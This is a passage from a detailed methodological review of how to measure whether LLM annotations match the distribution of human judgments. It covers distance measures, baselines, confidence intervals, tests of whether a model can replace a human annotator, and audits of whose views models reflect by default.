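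Wasserstein distance also assumes that the steps between neighboring labels are equally large, but people may not see the step from "neutral" to "agree" as the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". It is unsuitable for labels without an order, such as joy, anger and surprise, because the score would depend on the order in which the researcher happened to list them.

### Finding the texts that divide people

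A moderator may only need a list of the texts that people are likely to disagree about, rather than exact percentages. To test whether a model can identify these texts, a researcher can measure disagreement on each text, once for people and once for the model, and correlate the two across texts. With yes/no labels, disagreement is usually measured by the variance, p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous answer. With more than two possible labels, it is usually measured by entropy, −Σ_c p(c) log p(c).

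The correlation doesn't depend on which side the majority takes, because shares of 20% and 80% have the same variance. It also doesn't depend on the overall level, so a model that greatly underestimates disagreement everywhere can still have a perfect correlation. Ni and colleagues give an example in which correlation and distance rank two models in opposite orders:

| | Text 1 | Text 2 | Average distance | Correlation of variances |
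|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 40% | – | – |
| Model A | 40% | 33% | 0.07 | −1 |
| Model B | 15% | 40% | 0.09 | +1 |

Two texts with different variances always give a correlation of 1 or −1, so the contrast would be less extreme in a real dataset. Model A still estimates the shares slightly better, while Model B is better at picking out the more contested text.

*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) finds that LLMs match people's emotion labels better than they match people's uncertainty. When a model gives only one label per text, the instability of that label may indicate where people disagree. In *Observational Equivalence*, small changes to the prompt altered most models' answers significantly more often on texts that human coders disagreed about.

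### Two ways to get a good score by accident

The first mistake is to pool the texts before comparing model labels with human labels. Suppose 90% of people find one text offensive and 10% find another offensive, while a model estimates 10% and 90%. The human and model averages over the two texts are both 50%, so the pooled distance is 0. But the model is off by 80 percentage points on each text, so the average distance per text is 80 points.

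The pooled distance cannot be larger than the average distance per text. A large pooled gap, like the one for hateful comments in *MultiSoc-4D*, therefore means there are errors on individual texts, but a small gap is not evidence that there are none. Pooling is fine if the only question is how common offensive comments are on a forum. For anything else, the researcher should calculate the distance for each text, and separately for each group if groups matter. Meister and colleagues average over questions and groups in this way.

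The second mistake is to test only on contested texts, which favours a model that always answers "50%". Suppose 40%, 50% and 60% of people find three texts offensive. The flat answer has an average distance of about 7 points. A model that estimates 55%, 65% and 75% ranks the texts correctly, but its average distance is 15 points. On a text that 95% of people find offensive, the flat answer would be 45 points off.

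Something like this probably happened in Ni and colleagues' study. They fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small classifier, to predict people's preferences between chatbot replies. On a random sample, its predicted disagreement had a correlation of only 0.003 with people's, so it was almost useless for identifying contested comparisons. But on the most contested comparisons, its average distance was 0.094, less than half the best average for prompted LLMs (0.202). The most likely explanation is that it gave nearly every comparison a probability close to 50%. Scoring clear and contested texts separately, and also reporting the correlation, makes this problem easy to spot.

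### Baselines

A distance of 0.25 could be good or bad, depending on the dataset. Four baselines help to show which:

| Baseline | What it predicts | Why it is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | An equal share for every label | Exposes flat answers |
| Majority | 100% for the label most people chose on that text | Gives the score of a perfect hard-label annotator |
| Corpus average | The average human distribution, for every text | Shows how much a model can achieve without reading the text |
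| Human half | One half of a text's raters predicts the other half | Shows how well people predict people |

The corpus average should come from training texts, not the texts in the test, and it isn't always the best constant answer. Suppose 60% of the texts are hateful to nobody, and each of the others is hateful to half of people. The corpus average is then 20%. Predicting 20% for every text gives an average total variation of 0.24, while predicting 0% gives 0.20. When a label is rare, total variation can therefore favour a model that never predicts it. When Kurniawan and colleagues trained a model to minimise total variation on tweets about Brexit, it gave every tweet a zero probability of hate speech. The best constant answer is therefore worth reporting alongside the corpus average.

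Simple baselines are often hard to beat. For irony, Leonardelli and colleagues used a baseline that gave every text the most common soft label from the training data. It scored 0.26 on the total variation scale, compared with 0.21 for the winning system, and two competing systems did worse than the baseline.

Baselines also help catch mistakes in the calculations. Meister and colleagues report 0.712 for the majority baseline and 0.363 for the uniform baseline. On any question, the majority baseline's distance is 1 minus the share of people who chose the top answer, so 0.712 would mean that the top answer's share averaged only 29%. If the questions had four options, answers spread that evenly would give a uniform baseline below 0.12. The two figures are therefore inconsistent unless many questions had far more options. The majority figure may be missing a factor of a half.

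*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) gives a good example of a human-half baseline. It compares human and model labels for solidarity with migrants, using both detailed labels and broader categories. These are the total variation distances:

| Comparison | Detailed labels | Broad labels |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the people against the other | 0.45 | 0.19 |
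| Several models combined, against people | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 against people | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B against people | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Randomised baseline | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The combined models seem almost as good as half the human panel on detailed labels, but they are clearly worse on broad labels, because people agree much more on those and there is less noise to hide the models' errors. GPT-5 and Llama tie on the detailed labels, but GPT-5 does better on the broad ones, so more of GPT-5's errors than Llama's must be confusions between similar labels.

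### How much the choice of measure matters

Kurniawan and colleagues generated random pairs of human and model distributions and checked how closely the measures correlated. Soft accuracy and Jensen-Shannon divergence always correlated above 0.9 once their scales were set to run in the same direction. Ordinary accuracy's correlation with soft accuracy ranged from about 0 to 0.73, and the correlation of entropies was nearly unrelated to every other measure. The measures probably agree more on real models than on random distributions, because a better model tends to improve in several ways at once.

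They can still swap places, however. These are Ni and colleagues' results for a random sample of chatbot preferences, averaged over five model sizes, with stated percentages and no examples in the prompt:

| Reasoning | F1 on the majority label | Correlation of variances | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | **0.718** | 0.143 | 0.254 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.677 | **0.177** | 0.250 |
| R1 models | 0.705 | 0.136 | **0.247** |

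Each of the three comes out best on a different measure, so a researcher who reported only one measure could recommend any of them. The distances in the last column are so close, though, that their ranking may be due to chance.

To find out which measure people would trust, Kurniawan and colleagues turned to lawyers. They used descriptions of legal problems that practising lawyers had sorted into 33 areas of law. For each description, lawyers saw the real distribution of answers and a model's prediction, without being told which was which, and chose the more accurate. The researchers then correlated each measure with how often lawyers chose the model's prediction, across about 25 combinations of model and training method:

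| Measure | Correlation with lawyers' choices |
|---|---|
| Jensen-Shannon, reversed so that higher is better | 0.69 |
| Soft micro-F1 (soft accuracy for texts with several labels) | 0.61 |
| Ordinary micro-F1 | 0.44 |
| Correlation of entropies | −0.20 |

Only the top two were statistically significant. Kurniawan and colleagues conclude that their soft measure matches human preference best, but Jensen-Shannon scored slightly higher in their results. With 25 data points, the difference between 0.69 and 0.61 is too small to show which is better.

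They also call the correlation of entropies a poor measure, but the experiment can't really show that. The correlation measures whether a model's labels have higher entropy on more contested descriptions, which the lawyers couldn't see because they judged one description at a time.

### Choosing a measure

The choice should start from what the labels are for, and then take account of the scale and the number of raters:

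| Purpose | Main measure |
|---|---|
| Acting on one label per text | Accuracy, with F1 for rare labels |
| Estimating how people split over unordered labels | Total variation |
| The same, with only a few raters per text | Cross-entropy or squared difference |
| Estimating ratings on an ordered scale | Wasserstein distance, divided by K − 1 |
| Finding contested texts | Correlation of variances or entropies |
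| Estimating how common a label is overall | Difference between the pooled shares |

If people can give a text several labels at once, researchers can treat each label as a separate yes/no question. It is best to choose the main measure before seeing results, since researchers may otherwise be tempted to pick the one on which their favoured model scores best.

A second measure is most useful if it captures something the first does not. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which studies whether a text or an image supports a statement, reports accuracy, total variation, Jensen-Shannon distance, and the correlation between human and model uncertainty. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance track each other closely, so accuracy and the correlation probably add more than the second distance does. The study also has each model produce a set of plausible labels, which is larger when the model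 is less certain. These sets come closer to measuring coverage than any of the distances do.

### Confidence intervals

Meister and colleagues put a 95% interval of ±0.006 around the scores for Claude Opus's and GPT-4's stated percentages. That is twice the gap between the two scores, so their order means very little. They calculated the intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the data, with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. Annotation data have two sources of chance, the texts and the raters, so the procedure should cover both:

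1. Draw as many texts as the dataset contains, with replacement.
2. For each text drawn, draw as many raters as it had, also with replacement. If the same people rated every text, as in DICES, draw people once and use all their ratings.
3. Recalculate both models' scores and take the difference.
4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Both models are compared on the same texts and raters in each round, so much of the noise cancels when we take the difference between their distances. Using the difference also avoids a problem with intervals for a single model's distance. With ten raters on an evenly split text, the noise floor is 0.12. Resampling the raters adds more noise and raises the floor to about 0.17, so the interval can lie entirely above the score it is meant to describe.

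Bootstrapping can't make up for a very small panel. If all three of a text's raters agree, every resample will be unanimous too, even if a fourth rater would have disagreed.

Leonardelli and colleagues instead used a significance test on the paired scores for each text. On paraphrases, the three leading systems scored 0.983, 1.120 and 1.200, but the differences were not statistically significant.

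### Results by group

An overall average can hide a group whose labels the model predicts badly. Lo and colleagues report scores over all labels together, per text, per user, and per demographic trait. For the per-user score, they calculate a score for each person and average them, so someone who labelled 500 texts counts the same as someone who labelled ten.

Distances have a higher noise floor when panels are small, which can look like unfair treatment. If 50 women and 10 non-binary people rate each text and both groups split evenly, a perfect model's average distance would be 0.06 for women and 0.12 for non-binary people. The researcher can avoid this by repeatedly drawing ten women at random and comparing the groups at equal size, or by giving each group its own human-half baseline. The researcher should also report the signed average of q − p beside each group's distance to show the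 direction of the error.

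## Testing whether an LLM can replace a human annotator

To decide whether to stop hiring annotators, a researcher can test whether a model would do the job at least as well as one more person. This is more practical than just knowing that the model's labels are 0.2 away from people's, because people's labels also differ from one another. Several statistical tests make this comparison and give a yes-or-no result.

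### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compare the model with each member of a small human panel. At least three people label the same texts, and 50 to 100 texts are usually enough. The researcher then follows these steps:

1. Leave one person out. For each text, find the share of the remaining people who gave the same label as the model, and the share who gave the same label as the person left out. (For ratings on a scale, use the size of the error instead.)
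2. Calculate how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from the person's figure, because the model is cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the model's figure is significantly higher than the person's reduced one.
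5. Repeat this for every person, and correct the p-values for the number of tests.
6. Pass the model if it wins against at least half of the people.

The t statistic in step 4 is

t = (d̄ − ε) / (s / √n),

where d̄ is the person's figure minus the model's, s is the standard deviation of the differences on individual texts, and n is the number of texts. A large negative value favours the model.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each label 100 comments as offensive or not. They all agree on 70 comments, and the model contradicts them on 8 of those. On the other 30, two of them outvote the third. The model sides with the majority on 22 of these, and the outvoted person is Ana 12 times, Ben 8 times and Carla twice. Every other comparison is a tie. With an allowance of 0.1, the results are:

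| Person left out | Model at least as good | Person at least as good | p-value | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 92% | 88% | 0.001 | Yes |
| Ben | 92% | 92% | 0.007 | Yes |
| Carla | 92% | 98% | 0.10 | No |

The first two p-values are still significant after the correction, so the model wins against two of the three people and passes. It would win against none of them without the allowance and all three with an allowance of 0.2.

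Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. With plain prompts, the models passed in 25 of 56 combinations of model and dataset. At least one model passed on eight of the datasets, and two models passed on a ninth when four examples were added to the prompt. No model passed at choosing the better of two chatbot conversations, which is a common task for LLM annotators. Results also varied within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, every model passed at judging colour, but the models did poorly at judging asymmetry and irregular borders.

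The allowance mattered as much in these experiments as in the example. With an allowance below 0.05, none of the four models they checked passed on more than one dataset. Above 0.3, all four passed on eight of the ten datasets. A pass therefore depends partly on how much accuracy the researcher is willing to give up for cheaper labels, so anyone reporting a pass should state the allowance and the reason for it.

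The test also has a weakness when one label is very common. Experts who rated the factual consistency of summaries gave the top score 89% of the time, so a model that gave every summary the top score would tie with them on most texts and pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving more weight to texts whose majority label is rarer, which should fix this.

### Testing without shared annotators

The Alternative Annotator Test requires a record of who gave each label, and each person must have labelled a fair number of the texts. Many datasets don't meet these conditions. In one hate speech dataset, 7,912 annotators each labelled only about six of the test texts.

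Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, avoid the problem by measuring how a panel's agreement changes when the model takes one of its seats. The researcher draws a random sample of texts, with replacement, and picks three human labels for each. Krippendorff's alpha for these labels is R_h. The researcher then replaces one label per text, chosen at random, with the model's label and calculates alpha again, which gives R_m. After several hundred repetitions, the model passes if

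R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h)

is above zero in at least 95% of them. The last term lets disagreement rise by up to 10%. If the human panel's alpha is 0.6, for example, the mixed panel's can fall to 0.56. Larger panels get a smaller allowance, because one label out of ten affects alpha less than one out of three.

Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The model passes if it doesn't lower agreement by more than the allowance. The test compares the model with a typical annotator rather than a particular person, so each text needs at least three labels, but the texts don't need to share annotators. However, the test can't show which annotators the model resembles.

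Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35%). With each model's best prompt, they passed in 95 (47%), though some of that increase is probably luck, since each model got up to five tries on the same data. The task mattered more than the model. With the default prompt, every model passed at working out star ratings from restaurant reviews, and none passed at rating hate speech or the persuasiveness of arguments.

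One image dataset had known correct answers, so it could be used to check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer.

The test is less reliable when people hardly agree. In simulations where the human alpha was below 0.05, a model that gave random labels passed 62–92% of the time. It never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the human alpha is above 0.2. A model that always gave the most common label rarely passed, because alpha corrects for chance agreement.

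The two tests often give different results. On the nine datasets where researchers could run both, the tests agreed in 68 of 94 cases. For irony, nine of the eleven models passed AltRA-Test and none passed the Alternative Annotator Test. For chatbot safety, four passed AltRA-Test and nine passed the Alternative Annotator Test. There was no correct answer to show which test was right, so a researcher could often get the result they wanted by running both and choosing which to report.

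### Testing for equivalence

A researcher may want a model that people couldn't pick out from a human panel, so adding it should neither lower nor raise agreement much. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) call their version of this test a Statistical Turing Test. They calculate alpha, a measure of agreement, for a human panel, then put the model in each person's place in turn and recalculate alpha on the same resampled texts. They use two one-sided tests to check that the model neither lowers nor raises average agreement by more than a set margin. The model passes only if both results are significant.

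The margin comes from people. He and colleagues measure alpha in two separate human groups, take the difference, and multiply it by a fraction such as 0.5. They applied the test to GPT-4o mini on film ratings and on judgments of whether political statements were true:

| | Film ratings | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Alpha, model in one seat | 0.199 | 0.100 |
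| Alpha, random labels in one seat | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

The model passed on films and failed on political statements. He and colleagues attribute this to the tasks, since judging political statements takes knowledge and people bring their own beliefs to it. The failure on political statements is weak evidence for this explanation, though it may be correct. Replacing one person's labels with the model's changed alpha by only 0.002, and random labels came closer to passing. The panel had 43 people, so changing one person's labels made little difference whatever the new labels were.

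If two human groups have the same alpha, the margin is zero and no model can pass, however well it imitates people. On the political statements, the margin's standard deviation across repeated runs was 0.030, nearly as large as the margin. The t-test also treats each resampled alpha as a new observation, so a researcher can lower the p-value by resampling more often without collecting new labels.

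Omar and colleagues built an equivalence version of AltRA-Test. It avoids the first two problems by using small panels and basing its margin on the level of human disagreement, but it needs far more data than the ordinary version. With 300 texts, a simulated model exactly as noisy as the human annotators passed only 52% of the time.

### Fourteen political science studies

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* makes a broader comparison, with no pass mark. The paper takes one yes/no classification task from each of 14 political science studies, such as spotting negative campaigning, and 100 texts per task. Its three authors, all PhD students, labelled the texts without discussing them, using the same written instructions as 13 LLMs. These are the average alphas, leaving out Mistral 7B, the oldest model:

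| Tasks | Between the three coders | Between each LLM and the coders |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The study also included 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the coders less than the LLMs did on both sets of tasks. This supports using a recent LLM in place of crowd workers if the aim is to label texts as these coders would. It is weaker evidence that the crowd workers were careless. Three graduate students at one university may read a political speech differently from most of the public, and a model that agrees with them could be further from the public than the crowd workers are.

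The coders are also a fairly easy standard to match. They had no training or practice round, and on one task, identifying emotive rhetoric, their alpha was −0.02. When the authors rewrote the instructions for another task, agreement between the coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several LLMs reached nearly the same level. So some of the original disagreement came from vague instructions, as in Röttger and colleagues' experiment with hate speech guidelines.

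The LLMs disagreed with one another most on the texts that the coders also disagreed on, so a researcher can use the models' disagreements to decide which texts people should review. *Observational Equivalence* also proposes leaving contested texts undecided in the final estimate. If 50 of 100 texts are clearly positive, 30 are clearly negative and 20 could reasonably be either, the share of positive texts is between 50% and 70%.

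### How a model can pass while misrepresenting people

On the second set of tasks, every LLM except Mistral 7B agreed with the coders at least slightly more than the coders agreed with one another. A model can do this just by giving the most common answer. Suppose 60% of people say "yes" to a text and 40% say "no". Two randomly chosen people will give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always says "yes" will agree with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, even though it never represents the 40% who say "no".

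Now suppose 100 texts all divide people 60/40, though the majority says "yes" to some and "no" to others. One model always gives the majority's answer. Another answers as a randomly chosen person would, so it gives the minority's answer 40% of the time. With three annotators and an allowance of 0.1, the Alternative Annotator Test favours the first model:

| | Majority's answer | A random person's answer |
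|---|---|---|
| Agreement with another person | 60% | 52% |
| Typical t statistic | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| Result | Passes comfortably | Borderline |
| Total variation distance over many runs | 0.40 | 0 |

The second model represents people perfectly, but it has no advantage over any of them and can pass only because of the allowance. Calderon and colleagues prove more generally that, when labels are categories, the best possible model for their test always gives the panel's majority label.

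AltRA-Test has the same property. People agree too little on 60/40 texts to meet its recommended minimum, so suppose instead that 80% of people say "yes" to half of the texts and 80% say "no" to the rest. The human alpha is then 0.36. Replacing one of three annotators with a model that always gives the majority's answer raises alpha to 0.52, so the model passes easily. In the real results with the default prompt, the model raised agreement in 49 of the 71 passes. That could mean the model is more accurate than people if the task has right answers, but if the task is to judge offence, it may only mean that the model disagrees with the majority less often than people do.

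The test covers replacing only one annotator, but the researcher will usually go on to replace the whole panel. If the model replaces all three annotators, every text gets a unanimous label, even where people would have disagreed.

An equivalence test would catch this model, because it raises agreement by much more than the margin. But the test would miss a model that dissents as often as people do, though on the wrong texts. In the 80/20 example, suppose a fifth of the texts are about religion, and a model gives the minority's answer on those texts and the majority's answer on the rest. Its average agreement with people would be 68%, the same as between two people, so it would pass with enough texts. Anyone who used it to study attitudes to religion would mistake the minority's view for the majority's.

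A model can also pass the test while matching a smaller group poorly. Omar and colleagues simulated a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model that copied the larger group usually passed, while one that copied the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the panel. They suggest running the test separately within each group. On DICES-350, the chatbot safety dataset, four models passed on the whole panel, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

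The group results are only suggestive. The three models failed narrowly, and 13 tests give each model many chances to fail by bad luck. In eight of the groups, human agreement was below the recommended minimum of 0.2. Even within a group, a model can pass by always giving the majority's answer.

Calderon and colleagues recognise that minority opinions can matter on subjective tasks. They suggest giving more weight to annotators from minority groups, or to texts that only one person flagged. These weights can change which label scores best, but the model still gives only one label per text.

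### When a replacement test is enough

A replacement test is enough when the researcher needs one label per text and would have used the majority's label. Most tasks with written rules and fairly high human agreement fit this description, such as sorting news articles by topic or checking posts against a detailed content policy. In these tasks, a pass shows that the model applies the rules about as well as another annotator would. The researcher should report the human agreement and the allowance with the result. They should also test each question separately, because models often pass on one question and fail on another about the same texts.

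If the spread of answers matters, the researcher also needs to compare distributions. The spread matters for soft training labels, estimates of how many people would object to a text, and comparisons between groups. It also matters when an LLM judges whether a chat model has become less toxic, as in Ali and colleagues' experiment, if people disagree about what is toxic. For each text, the researcher can compare the LLM's stated percentages with the percentage of people who gave each answer.

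The second test needs many more labels than AltRA-Test, which takes about 300, or three for each of 100 texts. Because of the noise floor, three labels are too few to check the model's percentage for each text, and collecting 50 per text would take 5,000 labels. A researcher who can't afford that could collect 50 labels on each of 20 texts, including both clear and contested ones, and run AltRA-Test on the rest.

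## Estimating how a particular group would judge

A model that passes a test on a mixed panel of annotators may still give labels much closer to those of some annotators than others. If a researcher wants to know how one group would judge a text but doesn't mention the group in the prompt, they have to find out whose labels the model's own labels resemble. Mentioning the group changes the task, because the model then has to estimate the group's view rather than give its own label.

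### Whose labels a model gives by default

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models with 60 American groups on 1,498 survey questions, using a score based on Wasserstein distance in which 1 is a perfect match. OpenAI's davinci, which had only learned to predict text, scored 0.77 for both liberal and very conservative Americans. Its successor text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, scored 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for very conservative people. All nine models matched people over 65, Mormons and widowed people poorly. Naming a group in the prompt helped only modestly.

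These models are long obsolete. The study also used token probabilities, which are usually too concentrated, so part of the mismatch probably came from the method.

Schäfer and colleagues asked the same question about annotation in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*. They had GPT-4o and Claude rate texts from POPQUORN without describing a rater, then measured how far each rating was from each participant's on the five-point scale. For offensiveness, the models were about 0.2 points further from Black participants than from White ones. The distance also grew by about 0.01 points for each year of a participant's age, or about 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. The largest differences were for politeness, where the models were 0.34 to 0.57 points further from people who hadn't finished high school than from more educated groups, though those people supplied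 only 76 of the 11,151 politeness ratings. Gender made no significant difference, and all the traits together explained little of the variation, so they don't describe a single default persona.

Other audits suggest that most of these differences depend on the dataset. *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (Alipour, Sen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash on five datasets of offensive or hateful language. The models' ratings were closer to women's on four datasets and to men's on the fifth. The only gap that appeared on all five was that the models' ratings correlated less well with Black annotators' average ratings than with White annotators'. On POPQUORN, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.42 for Black annotators and 0.67 for White annotators.

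Part of that gap is probably noise. In POPQUORN, the average rating from Black annotators usually comes from one or two people per comment, while the average from White annotators comes from about seven. If any two people's ratings correlate at, say, 0.3, a model that predicted both groups equally well would still score 22–37% lower for Black annotators. The actual score was 37% lower. The same noise may help explain why *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) found more variance in Black and Asian annotators' average ratings than in White annotators'. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Schäfer and colleagues also found a gap when they compared the models with individual ratings, which avoids the problem of averaging only a few ratings.

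Alipour and colleagues also tried to predict when a model's label would match a particular person's. Gender and ethnicity explained almost nothing (a pseudo-R² of 0.015, where 0 means no explanatory power). Adding other factors, such as how much people disagreed about the text and how readily the annotator took offence, raised the pseudo-R² to 0.213. The models agreed more with people who took offence readily.

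*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) concludes from four datasets that under-representing particular groups "is not a substantial concern". The three models tested agreed slightly more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators about toxicity in the NLPositionality dataset. The best predictor of the models' agreement with annotators was how much the annotators agreed with one another.

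That conclusion is too strong, because Brown and colleagues put everyone who wasn't white into one category. On NLPositionality, Alipour and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.65 with Asian annotators' ratings and 0.41 with Black annotators', a difference that a combined category would hide. Brown and colleagues also didn't test age. The audits make a gap between Black and White annotators plausible for American data in English. Researchers interested in any other gap need to check for it on their own texts.

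There is less evidence about people outside the United States. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) built a numerical profile of each of four small open models from texts where the model's label matched no annotator's. They measured how similar the real annotators were to each profile. Men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa were usually the least similar, although they were the largest group in the panel, with 169 people. Lai and colleagues suspect a bias in the data used to train all four models.

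However, the gap is very small. About 22% of these men (37) were among the most similar quarter of annotators, compared with 42 expected by chance, and a difference of five could easily be luck. The group came last with all twelve profiles based on three other datasets, but the twelve figures were almost identical, so they are closer to one result than to twelve. When the profiles came from the same dataset as the annotators, the group came last for only two of the four models.

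Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, had 17 models label 5,000 comments in Bangla. They changed only the annotator's identity in the prompt, for example from male to female, and counted any change of label as bias. They found widespread instability, and larger models weren't reliably more stable than smaller ones. This is a good reason for caution with these models in Bangla, but it doesn't show whose views the models represent, since the experiment didn't compare their labels with those of real women and men. If Bangla-speaking women and men judge a comment differently, a model that represents both accurately should change its label.

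### The group mean as a target

Amin and colleagues want a model to estimate the group mean, which here is the share of a group's members who would call a text toxic. A woman who labels a comment for herself provides one sample from women's views, while anyone who answers the question "What percentage of women would find this comment toxic?" provides an estimate of the mean. Estimating the mean this way is called perspective-taking, as opposed to persona prompting.

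Suppose k people or models each estimate a group mean p. Estimate i can be written as

fᵢ = p + b + rᵢ

Here b is the bias, the average error that all the estimates share. Each estimate's remaining error, rᵢ, has mean zero and variance V, and γ is the correlation between the remaining errors of any two estimates.

If we average the k estimates, the error is b plus the average of the rᵢ. The expected squared error is therefore b² plus the variance of that average, because the cross term is zero. The variance contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, all divided by k²:

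[kV + k(k − 1)γV] / k² = γV + (1 − γ)V/k

So the full expression is

expected squared error = b² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

Adding annotators shrinks only the last term. The bias remains, and so does the middle term, a correlation floor that exists because people with similar backgrounds tend to make similar mistakes.

### Why a biased model can beat an unbiased person

Suppose 60% of women find a comment toxic. The label of one woman chosen at random is an unbiased estimate of that share, since the average over many such women would be 60%. But each label is either 0 or 1, so its variance, and therefore its expected squared error, is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A model that always answers 75% has a bias of 0.15 and no variance, so its squared error is 0.15², or about 0.023.

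The table also includes people who estimate women's views. For illustration, suppose they guess 15 points too low on average, and their remaining errors have a variance of 0.04 and a correlation of 0.3.

| Answers averaged | Women's own labels | People's estimates | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 | 0.063 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 0.080 | 0.044 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.037 | 0.023 |
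| 50 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.023 |

The model is more accurate than the average of ten women's labels but less accurate than the average of eleven. As more are averaged, the error of people's estimates levels off at about 0.035, while the error of women's own labels keeps falling towards zero.

Much of the model's advantage comes from answering with a percentage. Someone who answered "50%" without reading the comment would have a squared error of 0.01, the same as averaging 24 women's labels. It is therefore easy to beat one person on a contested text.

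### What the experiment found

Amin and colleagues' 120 comments covered a range of toxicity levels. About 55 women and 55 men gave their own label for each comment, and the share of each group who chose "toxic" or "very toxic" served as the true group mean. Other people, about eight per comment for each group, estimated that share, as did the models, which saw the same definitions of toxicity but none of the labels.

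For women, one estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels. The comparison slightly favoured the women, because their labels came from the same panel that supplied the true mean. But matching so few labels is not a high standard. On a comment that splits women 60/40, the average of three to five labels would typically be 22 to 28 percentage points off. The model's typical error over all the comments was probably smaller than that, because some comments had nearly unanimous labels.

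The GPT models also estimated the views of women, men and non-binary people with lower error than human estimators did. The human estimators tended to guess too low. Averaging more of their estimates helped only up to a point, as expected from the correlation floor.

These results depend on the LLM, since some models did better than people and others did worse. Larger models weren't always better. Asking one model repeatedly helped little because its answers hardly varied. Combining models from different families reduced the error modestly, but often did worse than using the best model alone.

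Amin and colleagues also propose an explanation for people's errors that divides bias into two parts. Someone may picture the wrong mix of group members and apply their own standard when turning that picture into a number. If each mistake lowers the estimate by 0.1, the combined squared error is 0.2², or 0.04, which is twice the sum of the separate squares. They suggest that people's two mistakes often push the estimate in the same direction because both come from their own social circle, whereas a model's two mistakes come from different stages of training and may cancel out.

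The results fit this explanation only loosely. Women were much less accurate than men about men's judgments, but men were less accurate than women about women's judgments by a smaller margin. Nobody can observe the two parts of the bias separately, so the experiment can't confirm the explanation.

Comparing models before and after they were trained to follow instructions also gives suggestive evidence. For Gemma 3 12B, this training cut the variance from about 0.033 to 0.001 but raised the average bias from 0.9 to 9.8 points. Overestimates and underestimates on different comments can cancel out in the average bias, so the original model wasn't necessarily accurate on individual comments.

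### When reasoning makes estimates worse

Turning on a model's built-in reasoning often increased its bias, especially for non-binary people. Amin and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found that the models had often switched from estimating how people would react to assessing whether the comment met the definition of toxicity. They call this criterion drift.

One comment said that men are trash. Qwen3 32B estimated that 42% of non-binary people would find it toxic, reasoning that the insult targeted men rather than them. The actual figure among non-binary annotators was 89%. Ni and colleagues found a similar pattern in the R1 models' reasoning.

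Reasoning sometimes made a model more accurate only because it lowered estimates that had been too high. Non-binary annotators called the comments toxic 63% of the time on average. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B's average estimate was 79%, so lowering it made it more accurate. Qwen3 32B's average was already 61% without reasoning, so the same shift made it less accurate. A researcher needs some human labels to know whether reasoning will make a model's estimates more or less accurate.

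### Small and specific groups

Amin and colleagues used DICES-350 to test narrower groups. All 16 models had higher error for college-educated women than for college-educated people overall, and higher still for college-educated Black and Latino women. The researchers attribute this to sparse or stereotyped training data about specific groups.

That may be right, but the human mean that a model is compared against also becomes less reliable as the group shrinks. Sampling noise in that mean adds at most 0.005 to the model's squared error with 50 raters, and at most 0.025 with ten.

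Noise can't fully explain the results, because several models became more accurate as the groups narrowed from Gen Z to Gen Z men, and then to Gen Z men with no more than a high school education. A specific group can apparently be easier to predict than the broader group that contains it.

Error was also generally higher for groups that make up less of the population. For example, it was higher for Black people than for White people. Noise is a less likely explanation here, because Aroyo and colleagues aimed to recruit equal numbers of people from each racial group.

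Amin and colleagues told the models to judge only the chatbot's final reply, but *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) finds that human annotators in DICES judged the whole interaction. Some annotators may therefore have been reacting to the user's provocations, in which case part of the models' apparent error would come from their instructions.

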